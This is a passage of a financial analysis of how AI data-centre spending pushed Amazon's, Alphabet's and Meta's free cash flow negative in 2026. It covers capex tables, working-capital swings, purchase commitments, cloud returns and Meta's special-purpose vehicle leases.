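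100 = 30 × [1/(1+*r*) + 1/(1+*r*)² + … + 1/(1+*r*)⁶]

The brackets in the two formulas are the same, so returns exactly cover spending when *g* equals *r*. If spending grows at a steady rate above *r*, free cash flow stays negative for as long as that growth continues.

At 70% growth, even an excellent investment makes free cash flow negative, so investors cannot use a negative figure to tell good spending from bad.

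| Yearly return on $100, for six years | Rate of return | Share covered at 70% growth | Share covered with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | About −3% | 21% | 90% |
| $30 | About 20% | 41% | 180% |
| $50 | About 45% | 68% | 300% |

The size of the shortfall does differ, so separate figures for the AI equipment's returns would be informative, but Amazon's accounts combine those returns with the cash from shopping, advertising and older cloud services. Those other businesses helped to pay for Amazon's net purchases in the year to September, so its operating cash flow covered 80% of them, far more than in any row of the table at 70% growth.

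The model also shows roughly how long a recovery takes. If spending grows 70% a year and then stops growing, returns cover 70% of it in the first flat year, 98% in the second and 124% in the third. Jassy's condition, that revenue should grow faster than capex, is met in the first flat year, when the gap starts to close, but free cash flow turns positive only in the third. Amazon had not yet met that condition in the third quarter, when AWS's sales grew 39% and its capex, by Fitzgerald's count, grew 102%.

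If the $30 payments start two years after the purchase (the long end of Jassy's range) instead of one, the rate of return drops from about 20% to about 15%. At 70% growth, the returns then cover only 24% of current spending. A year's wait for a power connection therefore makes a finished data centre a noticeably worse investment, even if it is full of paying customers afterwards.

So Jassy is right about the arithmetic, and whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how much the equipment earns. AWS's profits can be used for a rough estimate. Its operating income was $6.4 billion higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, or about $26 billion at a yearly rate. That is 22% of Amazon's net purchases in the twelve months to September 2025, which were $115.9 billion and would have been entering service over the following year. If equipment starts earning sooner, the purchases in the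 twelve months to March 2026 are a better comparison, and the figure is 17%.

Both figures are after depreciation. The model's $30 a year is about $13 after depreciation, so AWS appears to be doing better than the model's 20% return requires. This evidence is limited, however. Some of the extra profit came from older equipment and services, and severance costs had lowered AWS's profit in the earlier quarter. The evidence also covers only the first year or so of the equipment's life, and the return depends just as much on demand and on how well the chips hold up in years five and six.

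### The first AWS build-out

Jassy's main historical evidence is AWS. As the service grew rapidly, its capex rose and lowered Amazon's free cash flow. He recalls a senior leader opening the discussion at the 2014 review of AWS's plans by musing, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?"

AWS had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2014, about 5% of Amazon's total, according to the previous year's shareholder letter. By 2024 its revenue had grown about 37% a year to $108 billion, and its operating income was $39.8 billion, 58% of Amazon's total. Closing AWS in 2014 to protect free cash flow would therefore have been a big mistake.

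Amazon has been through such a period before and come out well, but it is hard to say how similar the two periods are. Jassy gives no capex or free cash flow figures for the first wave, so readers cannot compare its depth or length with the present one. The first wave is also a single case, remembered because it succeeded.

He does compare revenue, which was running at $58 million a year three years after AWS launched. Three years into the AI boom, revenue from AWS's AI services was running at over $15 billion a year, nearly 260 times as much. That growth is remarkably fast, but AWS began the AI boom with a huge customer base, which it lacked when it launched. The $15 billion was only about a tenth of AWS's revenue at the time, whereas AI accounted for most of the growth in Amazon's spending.

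The risk to Amazon is much larger now than in 2014. If AWS had failed then, Amazon would have lost a business that made up a twentieth of its sales. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS's capex of $51.1 billion exceeded its revenue of $46.0 billion. Amazon's planned capex for the whole company that year was about $220 billion, more than the $184 billion AWS would take in over a year at its third-quarter pace.

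Amazon has been consistent about this. Every year it reprints its first letter to shareholders, from 1997, in which its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that if he had to choose between good-looking accounts and the present value of future cash flows, he would take the cash flows. The model applies the same principle, since a company that invests at a 20% return eventually makes its owners richer if its capital costs less than 20%, even if the early years look bad.

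### The $220 billion plan and what comes after it

Amazon (2026) said in February that it expected strong long-term returns from its original $200 billion plan. Jassy said that Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion in July mainly because memory chips cost more, and that it would still be unable to meet all of the year's demand (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*).

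An increase in spending is worse for shareholders when it comes from higher prices than when it buys more machines. If equipment rises in price from $100 to $110 and still returns $30 a year, the model's rate of return falls from about 20% to about 16%. Amazon can avoid this by charging its customers more. Its own Trainium chips may also help. Jassy expects them to save tens of billions of dollars of capex a year once Amazon uses them at scale.

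Free cash flow should improve somewhat in the holiday quarter. That quarter produced about $16 billion in 2025 and was the only clearly positive one of the four to September 2026. If operating cash flow grows about 20% year on year, as it did in the third quarter, and Amazon spends only the $48 billion left in its plan, free cash flow for 2026 will be roughly minus $40 billion. If Amazon instead keeps buying at the third quarter's pace, the total will be closer to minus $70 billion. In May, analysts expected about minus $10 billion.

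Amazon told investors in October that it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. It gave no figure, but the increase probably means another year of negative free cash flow. On the same assumptions, operating cash flow in 2026 will be about $180 billion. If it then grows 29%, as it did in the year to September, it will reach about $230 billion in 2027, which would cover capex only if capex rose by no more than 5%.

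Jassy expects AWS's revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. Reaching a trillion from $184 billion would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten. He conceded on the October call that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said, "We can fund this plan." Amazon had already sold bonds to help pay for the spending, and at the end of March it held $143 billion in cash and marketable securities, $20 billion more than at the start of the year.

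Free cash flow also excludes Amazon's investments in other companies. Amazon spent $15.4 billion on acquisitions and such investments in the first quarter, nearly as much as the quarter's free cash outflow. Herrera reported in October that Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and had committed up to $15 billion more.

Investors reacted badly to Amazon's third-quarter results, and its shares fell about 7% in after-hours trading that evening. They had already fallen 4.3% that day to close at $243.79 (정, 2026, *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락*). Alphabet's shares had also plunged that day after it published its own results.

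It is hard to say how much of this was due to free cash flow. Amazon's profit per share was $1.89, below the $1.96 analysts expected, and its advertising sales of $19.6 billion were more than $1 billion below expectations. Its forecast of operating profit for the holiday quarter also disappointed. AWS did better than expected, and the capex plan for 2026 had not changed since July. But advertising and shopping supply much of the cash Amazon spends on data centres, so weakness there matters more to investors when free cash flow is already negative.

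## Alphabet: its first quarters of negative free cash flow

Alphabet had much further to fall than Amazon. Its free cash flow in 2025 was $73.3 billion, more than six times Amazon's, and it was still positive in the first quarter of 2026, at $10.1 billion. It then dropped to minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative quarter on record, and to minus $9.1 billion in the third. (凤凰网 called the third quarter the first negative one, which is a quarter late.)

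The figures below come from Rijo, from Alphabet's annual accounts and from the half-year totals in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 49% |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 53% |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 78% |
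| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 | 115% |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |

Capex rose every quarter, and its year-on-year growth increased from 83% to 114%. Free cash flow was $33.5 billion lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Higher capex accounts for $27.4 billion of the decline and lower operating cash flow for the other $6.1 billion.

At the end of June, Alphabet also had $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had received but not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Some of the third quarter's capex probably went toward paying those bills.

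Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter even though the company reported a profit of $112.2 billion. Most of that profit came from gains on shareholdings, which brought in almost no cash. At the end of June, Alphabet held $94.1 billion of shares in the rocket company SpaceX alone, all under restrictions on when it could sell them.

### Higher operating income, less cash

Alphabet's operating income rose 30% in the third quarter, to $40.6 billion, but its operating cash flow fell 13%.

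| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit (net income) | 35.0 | 26.5 | −8.5 |
| Remove gains and losses on securities | −10.9 | 9.0 | +19.9 |
| Add depreciation | 5.6 | 8.4 | +2.8 |
| Add pay in shares | 6.4 | 8.6 | +2.3 |
| Add deferred tax and other items | 8.5 | 7.2 | −1.3 |
| **Cash flow before working capital** | **44.6** | **59.7** | **+15.1** |
| Changes in working capital | 3.8 | −17.4 | −21.2 |
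| **Operating cash flow** | **48.4** | **42.3** | **−6.1** |

Profit fell because Alphabet's shareholdings lost value in the third quarter, after gaining value a year earlier. Neither change involved cash, so the second row excludes both. Before changes in working capital, the business generated 34% more cash than a year earlier, enough to cover the quarter's capex with $8.4 billion left over. Working capital therefore caused the whole fall in operating cash flow. It supplied $3.8 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and absorbed $17.4 billion a year later.

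| Working capital in Q3 2026 | Effect on cash, $ billion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Other assets | −7.8 | Alphabet paid for things it had yet to use or count as a cost |
| Unpaid customer bills | −3.9 | It billed more than it collected |
| Income taxes | −3.7 | It paid tax that it had owed from earlier |
| Inventory | −3.2 | It built up goods for sale |
| Accrued expenses | −1.2 | It paid off more old costs than it added new ones |
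| Unpaid supplier bills and rounding | −0.2 | Little change |
| Deferred revenue | +2.6 | Customers paid in advance |
| **Total** | **−17.4** | |

"Other assets" is a catch-all that usually includes prepayments to suppliers, and Alphabet probably makes many of these because it is signing supply contracts so quickly. The tax line appears to reflect timing, since it had added $8.3 billion to cash in the first half of the year.

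Accrued expenses account for $9.2 billion of the swing, the largest known part, because they added $8.1 billion to cash flow in the third quarter of 2025 and had only a small effect a year later. Most of that difference seems to come from fines by the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet recorded a $3.5 billion fine but did not yet pay it, which lowered its profit and raised its accrued expenses by the same amount. In 2026 it paid a $5.2 billion fine over Android, its phone software, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Alphabet had already charged that fine against profit in 2018. In 2026 it also recorded $1.0 billion for two fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which it has appealed. If all of these amounts went through accrued expenses in the two quarters, fines explain $7.7 billion of the $9.2 billion.

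Only the Android payment reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow. The fine recorded in 2025 did not affect that quarter's cash, because higher accrued expenses offset the lower profit. But the fine lowered operating income in 2025, which exaggerates the 30% rise since then. Excluding the fine, operating income rose about 17%, or about 20% if the $1.0 billion charge is also excluded.

### The stock of TPU systems

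Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. The company did not explain the increase when it reported its results, but it is probably due mainly to chips. Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and rents out their computing power from its own data centres. It now also sells complete TPU systems to other companies, including hardware, software and installation. Its inventory consists mainly of hardware for these systems and devices such as Pixel phones.

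A TPU system can reduce free cash flow in two ways. If Alphabet builds it for its own data centre, the cost is capex, and Alphabet recovers it over several years. If Alphabet builds the system to sell, the cost goes into inventory and lowers operating cash flow. Alphabet recovers that cost when the customer pays, which should be much sooner. It records most of the hardware revenue when the customer takes control of the system.

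So inventory is among the items most likely to reverse, though perhaps not soon. In July, Alphabet told analysts that it would book a small part of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2026 and most of it in 2027, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Until then it has to pay for components and assembly. If orders keep growing, Alphabet will replace each delivered batch with a larger one, and inventory may never shrink much. The sales also carry some risk, because some contracts include options that Alphabet treats as rights of return.

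### How much may reverse

The Android fine is the clearest one-off cost. Without it, free cash flow in the third quarter would have been about minus $3.9 billion. If inventory had also stayed level, free cash flow would have been minus $0.6 billion, still $25 billion below the third quarter of 2025.

Other working-capital items look more persistent. Inventory, unpaid customer bills and other assets absorbed $24.6 billion in the first half of 2026 and another $14.9 billion in the third quarter. Customers eventually pay, but when a business is doubling its sales every year, the new bills it sends out are larger than the old ones being paid. These items would probably release cash only if growth slowed.

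The rise in capex will outweigh any reversal for now. To meet its 2026 plan, Alphabet has to spend $12 billion to $22 billion more in the fourth quarter than in the third. It expects capex to exceed $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网. Operating cash flow was about $180 billion over the twelve months to September and would have to grow by two-thirds to cover that.

Counting pay in shares as a cost makes Alphabet's free cash flow even lower. Subtracting the $8.6 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter lowers it from minus $9.1 billion to minus $17.7 billion. The same adjustment lowers the figure for the first nine months of 2026 from minus $4.8 billion to about minus $28 billion. Like Meta, Alphabet also makes cash payments related to its share awards that it records as financing. These came to a net $12.1 billion in the first half, and subtracting them alone would have lowered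 free cash flow for that half from $4.3 billion to minus $7.8 billion.

Free cash flow also excludes acquisitions. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet spent $33.7 billion to buy companies and intangible assets, and $22.1 billion on non-marketable securities, including stakes in companies. The $55.8 billion total was more than its capex in any single quarter so far. Alphabet paid for all this partly by selling bonds and new shares, and it stopped buying back stock.

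### A trillion dollars of commitments

Alphabet has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. At the end of September it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments (contracts to buy goods and services later), equal to more than five years of operating cash flow at the current rate.

Most of these contracts are very recent. Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, put the total at $811 billion at the end of June. It had risen by nearly $500 billion in three months, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速！未履行采购承诺飙升至8110亿美元 算力扩张进入新阶段* (2026).

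The contracts cover chips, data centres, electricity, inventory and the rights to content such as video. Content is a small part, with fixed commitments of $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to that year's accounts. About $201 billion of the $811 billion in June was due within a year, and the remaining $610 billion or so was due later.

Much of what Alphabet has committed to buy is equipment, and the price will become capex when Alphabet pays. The $201 billion due by June 2027 is therefore largely capex that investors already expect. The rest will be recorded as inventory or as running costs such as electricity. 金融界 described the commitments as separate from Alphabet's capex budget, but adding the two together would count much of the same spending twice.

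Rijo puts Alphabet's obligations, including some due after 2031, at $1.08 trillion, most of which is purchase commitments. The rest, a little over $150 billion, is presumably mostly leases that have not yet started, on data centres and energy equipment. It cannot include all the guarantees in the table below, because the guarantees and leases together exceed that amount.

| Obligation at the end of September 2026 | $ billion | When it lowers free cash flow |
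|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | 924.4 | When Alphabet pays for what it ordered |
| Leases that have not started | 130.5 | As rent falls due, if they are operating leases |
| Backstops and guarantees | 98.5 | Only if another company fails to pay |

Free cash flow does not yet include any of this because it counts only payments. Under accounting rules, Alphabet generally owes nothing for the chips it has ordered until the supplier delivers them. Some of the lease payments may never appear in Alphabet's free cash flow, because its formula leaves out principal repayments on finance leases. Alphabet expects to take on more of these leases, mainly for data centres.

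The guarantees help other companies build, because a developer can borrow more easily for a new data centre when Alphabet promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. Alphabet may never have to pay anything, and in some cases it would receive assets if it did. But the guarantees have grown quickly. At the end of 2025, those for power equipment came to at most $5.7 billion. The $98.5 billion nine months later also covers data centres, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

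Alphabet warned in the *Item 1A Risk Factors* of its annual report for 2025 that such large, long contracts could increase its liabilities if it, its counterparties or its vendors failed to perform. A company can cut its capex plan within a few months if demand disappoints, but it may still have to take delivery under a signed contract or pay to get out of it. Alphabet therefore has less flexibility over its future free cash flow than its past record suggests.

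### What Google Cloud earns

Alphabet's case for these contracts depends largely on Google Cloud, its counterpart to AWS. Cloud's revenue has grown faster in each quarter of 2026, while growth in Google Search advertising has slowed. The table uses figures from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Alphabet's half-year accounts.

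| 2026 | Cloud revenue, $ billion | Growth on the year | Search revenue, $ billion | Growth on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 20.0 | 63% | 60.4 | 19% |
| Second quarter | 24.8 | 82% | 63.3 | 17% |
| Third quarter | 30.7 | 103% | 63.4 | 12% |

Cloud's operating income tripled in a year, from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, and its margin rose from about 24% to 36.2%. Melissa Otto, head of research at Visible Alpha, wrote that investors had worried the margin had peaked in the second quarter, according to Gerut.

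Google Cloud does even better on the rough test applied to AWS. Its extra operating income is about $30 billion at an annual rate, or 39% of Alphabet's capex in the twelve months to September 2025, compared with 22% for Amazon. Measured against capex in the twelve months to March 2026, the figures are 27% for Alphabet and 17% for Amazon. Alphabet spent some of this money on equipment for Search and for training its own AI models, so the return on Cloud's share would be higher.

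There are reasons to discount this. Sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to Cloud's growth, and a sale brings in revenue only once, rather than for years as renting out a chip does. Alphabet told analysts in July that TPU sales would put pressure on Cloud's margin. It also said it was renting expensive computing capacity from outside companies until its own was ready. Cloud's margin also leaves out some costs. Google Cloud and Google Services (the division with Search and YouTube) together had operating income of $50.3 billion, almost $10 billion more than the whole company. Part of the difference is the cost of developing Alphabet's general AI models, which it does not charge to either division.

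Alphabet's backlog of signed contracts was $567.7 billion at the end of September, up from $519.5 billion in June. The total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, so not all of it comes from unrelated customers. In June, Alphabet expected to turn just over half of the backlog into revenue within two years, or about $130 billion a year. That is only slightly more than Cloud's current annual revenue rate of $123 billion. To keep growing quickly, Cloud needs customers to sign new contracts or buy more than they have committed to.

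Alphabet's purchase commitments also exceed its backlog by more than $350 billion, so it is bound to buy considerably more than its customers are bound to buy from it. Advertising and subscriptions will use some of the capacity, and neither relies on long contracts, so the gap is not a measure of unwanted equipment. In the half-year to September, the purchase commitments grew far faster than the backlog.

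### The share price fall of October 29

Alphabet's main class of shares fell 12.64% on October 29, the day after the results, and closed at $283.82, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of the loss in market value during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion. The closing price implies a loss of roughly $500 billion, based on about 12.2 billion shares.

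Commentators gave several reasons. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors thought Cloud had done well and wrote, "The problem is everything else." He pointed to the slowdown in Search and fears that AI was taking business from it. Luke Lango, an independent analyst, thought some investors were wrongly selling because of the $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's shareholdings, which he linked to SpaceX and called "accounting noise". He also thought investors were penalising Alphabet for paying for its data centres with shareholders' money instead of its own cash.

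The paper loss reduced profit by 55 cents a share, but even without it, profit was $2.67 a share, well below the $3.02 that analysts expected. Operating income, which excludes such losses, was also $2.6 billion below expectations. 凤凰网 reported that this was the first time in almost four years that Alphabet had missed expectations for both revenue and profit. Cloud only narrowly beat expectations, as analysts had already forecast growth of about 100%.

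The advertising figures were weak in several places. Search revenue barely rose from the second quarter to the third, and its 12% growth on the year was below the 15% analysts expected. Clicks on ads on Google's own sites rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. On other companies' websites and apps, Google showed 14% fewer ads than a year earlier. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. If so, ad clicks are not keeping pace with searches. AI answers replacing some clicks could explain this, but so could a weaker advertising market.

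Weak advertising was only a small part of the cash problem that quarter. Search revenue missed expectations by $1.6 billion, while free cash flow missed by $6.4 billion. Weak advertising matters more for later years, because Google Services, which earned $39.2 billion of operating income in the quarter, still pays for most of the data centres. The shares had only dipped in July, when Kataria reported the first negative quarter. Investors seem to have tolerated negative free cash flow while Search revenue was growing at 17%, and to have become much less patient when that growth fell to 12% and Alphabet was planning another $100 billion of capex for 2027.

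## Meta: data centres paid for by advertising

Meta planned to spend nearly as much on equipment as Microsoft in 2026, but it has no cloud business to help pay for it. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Its advertising revenue was growing 26% a year, faster than Google's Search advertising, but Meta's free cash flow still fell below zero.

Meta (2025) reported free cash flow of $10.6 billion for the third quarter of 2025. The figures for the quarters since then come from Meta's later results and from Xinhua. Operating cash flow for the latest quarter is the sum of Xinhua's capex and free cash flow figures. Capex here includes principal payments on finance leases.

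| Quarter | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex, $ billion | Free cash flow, $ billion | Capex as a share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 30.0 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 65% |
| Q4 2025 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 61% |
| Q1 2026 | 32.2 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 62% |
| Q2 2026 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Q3 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |

Most of the drop came in the second quarter, when capex rose 57% from the previous quarter and operating cash flow hardly changed. Free cash flow fell to $784 million, the lowest since the third quarter of 2022, according to Axios' *Meta's free cash flow sinks*. It was $173 million in that earlier quarter, when Meta was concentrating on Reality Labs, its virtual-reality division.

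Operating cash flow in the latest quarter was only about 9% higher than a year earlier, although revenue had grown 26%. Costs grew faster than revenue, rising 36% even excluding a large legal charge.

Meta's free cash flow will probably be much worse in the fourth quarter. By Fitzgerald's count, Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so its plan leaves $49 billion to $59 billion for the last three. If operating cash flow again grows 9% from a year earlier, it will be about $40 billion, and free cash flow will be roughly between minus $10 billion and minus $20 billion. Free cash flow for all of 2026 would then be between about $1 billion and minus $9 billion.

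### How much of the legal charge was cash

The $9.89 billion legal charge in the third quarter was for a settlement with US state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. It cut operating income from $22.9 billion to $13.0 billion, but Meta probably paid less than 25% of it in cash before the end of September.

Meta (2026) announced the agreement in August and put the total at about $18 billion, payable in annual instalments over ten years. About $5.3 billion of this depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting similar limits for teenagers and making matching payments. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the guaranteed instalments at $1.17 billion a year, based on the payment schedules. The first was due by September 26, along with $75 million for the states' legal costs. A further $459 million settles separate complaints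 about Facebook sharing users' data, and may have fallen due in the same quarter.

These sums add up to between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion. Meta may have paid some of the money later, because a state receives nothing until a court has entered that state's judgment. But the schedules seem to leave out Texas, whose claims ESG Dive puts at about $1 billion of the $18 billion. Meta's figure for the guaranteed payments is about $0.5 billion higher than the one in the schedules. If that difference is Texas's guaranteed share and Meta paid all of it at once, the quarter's total would be about $2.2 billion, or 22% of the charge.

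The rest will lower free cash flow gradually. Nine more guaranteed instalments are due, one each January from 2027 to 2035, and each equals about 1% of Meta's 2025 operating cash flow. Together, the guaranteed payments exceed the charge by more than $2 billion, perhaps because Meta discounted the later ones to their present value or had recorded some of the cost earlier.

On the day Meta published its results, a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which is about equal to its free cash flow for the twelve months to September.

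### Returns that outsiders cannot see

When Amazon or Google rents out a server, the customer's payment appears in the cloud division's sales. Meta uses most of its servers itself. It runs AI models that choose the posts and videos people see, which can keep them on the app longer and make room for more ads. Other models match ads to the people most likely to respond, so advertisers are willing to pay more for each ad. The return on the equipment is therefore mixed into advertising revenue.

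The advertising figures fit this account. Meta showed 10% more ads in the third quarter than a year earlier, at an average price 14% higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The number of daily users grew only 3%, so each user saw about 7% more ads on average. Mark Zuckerberg said in July that AI was "accelerating our core business today". But ad prices also depend on the economy, on competitors and on which countries the users live in. Meta can isolate a new model's effect fairly well by giving it to some users and comparing them with the rest, but investors see only the total ad figures.

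Meta does worse than Amazon and Alphabet on the rough test applied to their cloud businesses. Without the legal charge, its third-quarter operating income was $2.3 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $9.4 billion at an annual rate. The annualised increase is 12% of its capex in the twelve months to March 2026, compared with 17% for Amazon and 27% for Alphabet.

The comparison is unfavourable to Meta because its operating income includes the costs of developing AI models and of Reality Labs, which lost $4.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Research and development is the main reason so little of the extra revenue became profit. Meta's revenue that quarter was $13.3 billion higher than a year earlier, while its research and development costs were $8.7 billion higher. The return on the spending looks rather low if this research is treated as a cost of today's advertising, but the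 advertising return looks much better if the research is treated as an investment in future products. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the cost belongs to each, because Meta's accounts do not divide it.

### Meta's plans for Muse

The Financial Times reported that when an analyst pressed Zuckerberg about his plans in April, he acknowledged that Meta did not have "a very precise plan" for how each product would grow from month to month. The remark is weaker evidence of bad planning than it sounds, since few companies could forecast new products month by month. But it left investors without a revenue forecast as precise as the spending figure.

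By October Meta had launched Muse, its new family of AI models. In the results published that month, Zuckerberg called one of them, Muse Wonder, the company's first frontier model (Meta, 2026). Meta told analysts that Muse was "very compute-intensive to run" but that its cost efficiency should improve more than tenfold in the next year. Muse would then be profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale". Meta thought efficiency was highly likely to keep improving quickly for another few years, which would make Muse highly profitable.

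If answering a batch of requests costs $100 and brings in $20, a tenfold improvement in efficiency cuts the cost to $10 and turns an $80 loss into a $10 profit. But competitors' costs are falling too, and if competition pushes the revenue from that batch down to $8, Meta loses money again. The improvement would also let existing data centres handle ten times as many requests, which is valuable only if people make them. So even if the efficiency forecast is entirely right, Muse could still disappoint, because Meta has yet to earn the revenue from it.

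Muse could pay for itself partly by making Meta's existing services cheaper to run. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reported that Muse models had lowered the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, outside the live service. This early result is encouraging, though savings often shrink when a system has to serve real users.

There was also little sign by October that Meta was selling computing capacity to others. In May the Financial Times noted that Meta had no cloud business to rent out space in its data centres. In the third quarter, all of Meta's revenue outside advertising, including sales of virtual-reality hardware, came to $1.5 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Any sales of computing capacity were therefore tiny compared with $34.9 billion of capex. This may change, as Zuckerberg spoke in July of "entirely new enterprise opportunities".

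Meta has no cloud business, so it would find it harder than Amazon to use spare capacity if its own products needed less than it had built. Amazon could use its existing sales force and software to look for other customers. Meta would have to build these first or find another large company to take whole buildings. But Meta has the advantage of not depending on a few AI developers to honour enormous contracts.

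Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading following the October results, but closed 7% lower the next day. Phillips noted that Meta had raised the bottom of its spending range and put off giving a figure for 2027; the company said only that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". Before the results, Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha had written that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would produce returns.

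### Two data centres that Meta will rent

Some of Meta's data centres barely affect its capex during construction. The Financial Times reported that technology companies, including Meta, had moved tens of billions of dollars of projects off their balance sheets through special-purpose vehicles. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to own and finance one project, often with outside investors.

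Meta has a 20% stake in data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, according to Fitzgerald. It has committed to invest $8.2 billion, or 20% of their expected cost of $41 billion, which leaves $32.8 billion for others to provide. It will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

In the usual arrangement for such projects, the vehicle owns the site and pays the builders. Outside investors supply most of the money and borrow much of it, either through the vehicle or through a company of their own that holds their stake. The lenders have a claim on the project and its future rent, and the technology company is not the borrower. When the building is ready, the technology company moves in and pays rent, which covers the interest, repays the loans and gives the owners a return. If the technology company owns a fifth of the vehicle, it gets a fifth of that return back.

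Lenders want protection in case the tenant leaves, because few other companies need a building of that size. The tenant may sign a long lease, or a shorter one with a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference, usually up to a limit, if the building is later worth less than an agreed amount. The length of the lease and the size of any guarantee largely determine how much risk the tenant keeps.

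The table compares how the two projects would affect Meta's accounts if it paid for them itself and if it used vehicles that it did not have to include in those accounts.

| | Meta pays for everything itself | The vehicles pay, and Meta rents |
|---|---|---|
| Capex during construction | $41 billion | Between nothing and $8.2 billion |
| Debt | Whatever Meta borrows | None of the vehicles' loans, but a lease liability once the lease starts |
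| Free cash flow during construction | Lower by $41 billion | Lower by $8.2 billion at most |
| Free cash flow after opening | No rent to pay | Lower by the rent each year |

Capex is given as a range because even Fitzgerald did not know whether Meta's 20% would appear in its capex or elsewhere on its balance sheet. If Meta records the money as an investment in another company, it will never count against free cash flow.

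The rent will reduce Meta's free cash flow whichever kind of lease it signs, because Meta's formula also subtracts principal payments on finance leases. If the rent had to repay the full $41 billion over 20 years with a 7% return, it would come to about $3.9 billion a year, or $77 billion in total. These round figures are illustrative and are not the terms of Meta's leases. The arrangement replaces a very large outflow before 2029 with a much smaller annual one that lasts for decades.

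The delay is large enough to matter to Meta's recent figures. The outside investors' $32.8 billion exceeds Meta's free cash flow of $25.1 billion for the twelve months to September. Spread evenly over four years, it would be about $2 billion a quarter, enough to double the outflow Meta reported in the third quarter. The vehicles may own only the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, as is common. Meta would then buy the servers itself and count them as capex.

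### Who loses if demand disappoints

While a lease runs, Meta bears most of the loss from weak demand, because it has to pay the rent whether or not it needs the computing power. It would also lose money on any servers it had bought for the site.

The outcome is less clear if Meta leaves when the lease ends. Suppose the two sites then sell for $20.5 billion, half their cost. Suppose also that the outside investors borrowed $26 billion of their $32.8 billion and have repaid none of it. Excluding the rent the investors have already received, the losses would be divided as follows, with and without a guarantee from Meta that covers the lenders in full.

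| Loss, $ billion | No guarantee | Lenders fully covered by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| Outside owners | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Lenders | 9.6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20.5** | **20.5** |

Meta owns a fifth of the sites in both cases, but the guarantee more than triples its loss. The ownership shares alone therefore greatly understate Meta's risk in the second case. The Financial Times also wrote that these vehicles can obscure who will have to pay if demand for data centres falls short.

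Under US accounting rules, a company generally has to include such a vehicle's assets and debts in its own accounts, whatever its ownership share, if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's results and could also take a significant part of its losses or gains. Otherwise, it records only its own stake and its lease.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the vehicles' debts out of Meta's accounts. Other investors own four-fifths of the projects, and a lender without a guarantee cannot demand repayment from Meta's advertising business. Meta is a tenant, and tenants do not normally list their landlord's mortgage among their own debts. It will still have to record a liability for the rent when each lease begins, and it cannot use the building before then.

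Critics can reply that an ordinary landlord does not put up a building worth tens of billions of dollars for a single tenant that also owns part of it. A short lease with options to renew keeps the recorded liability small, even if the tenant expects to stay for 20 years. If the tenant has also guaranteed the building's value, it bears much of the risk it would have borne by borrowing the money and owning the building itself. Meta's own definition of free cash flow gives the critics some support, since applying the reasoning behind its treatment of finance leases to the Louisiana and Texas sites would mean counting their cost during construction too.

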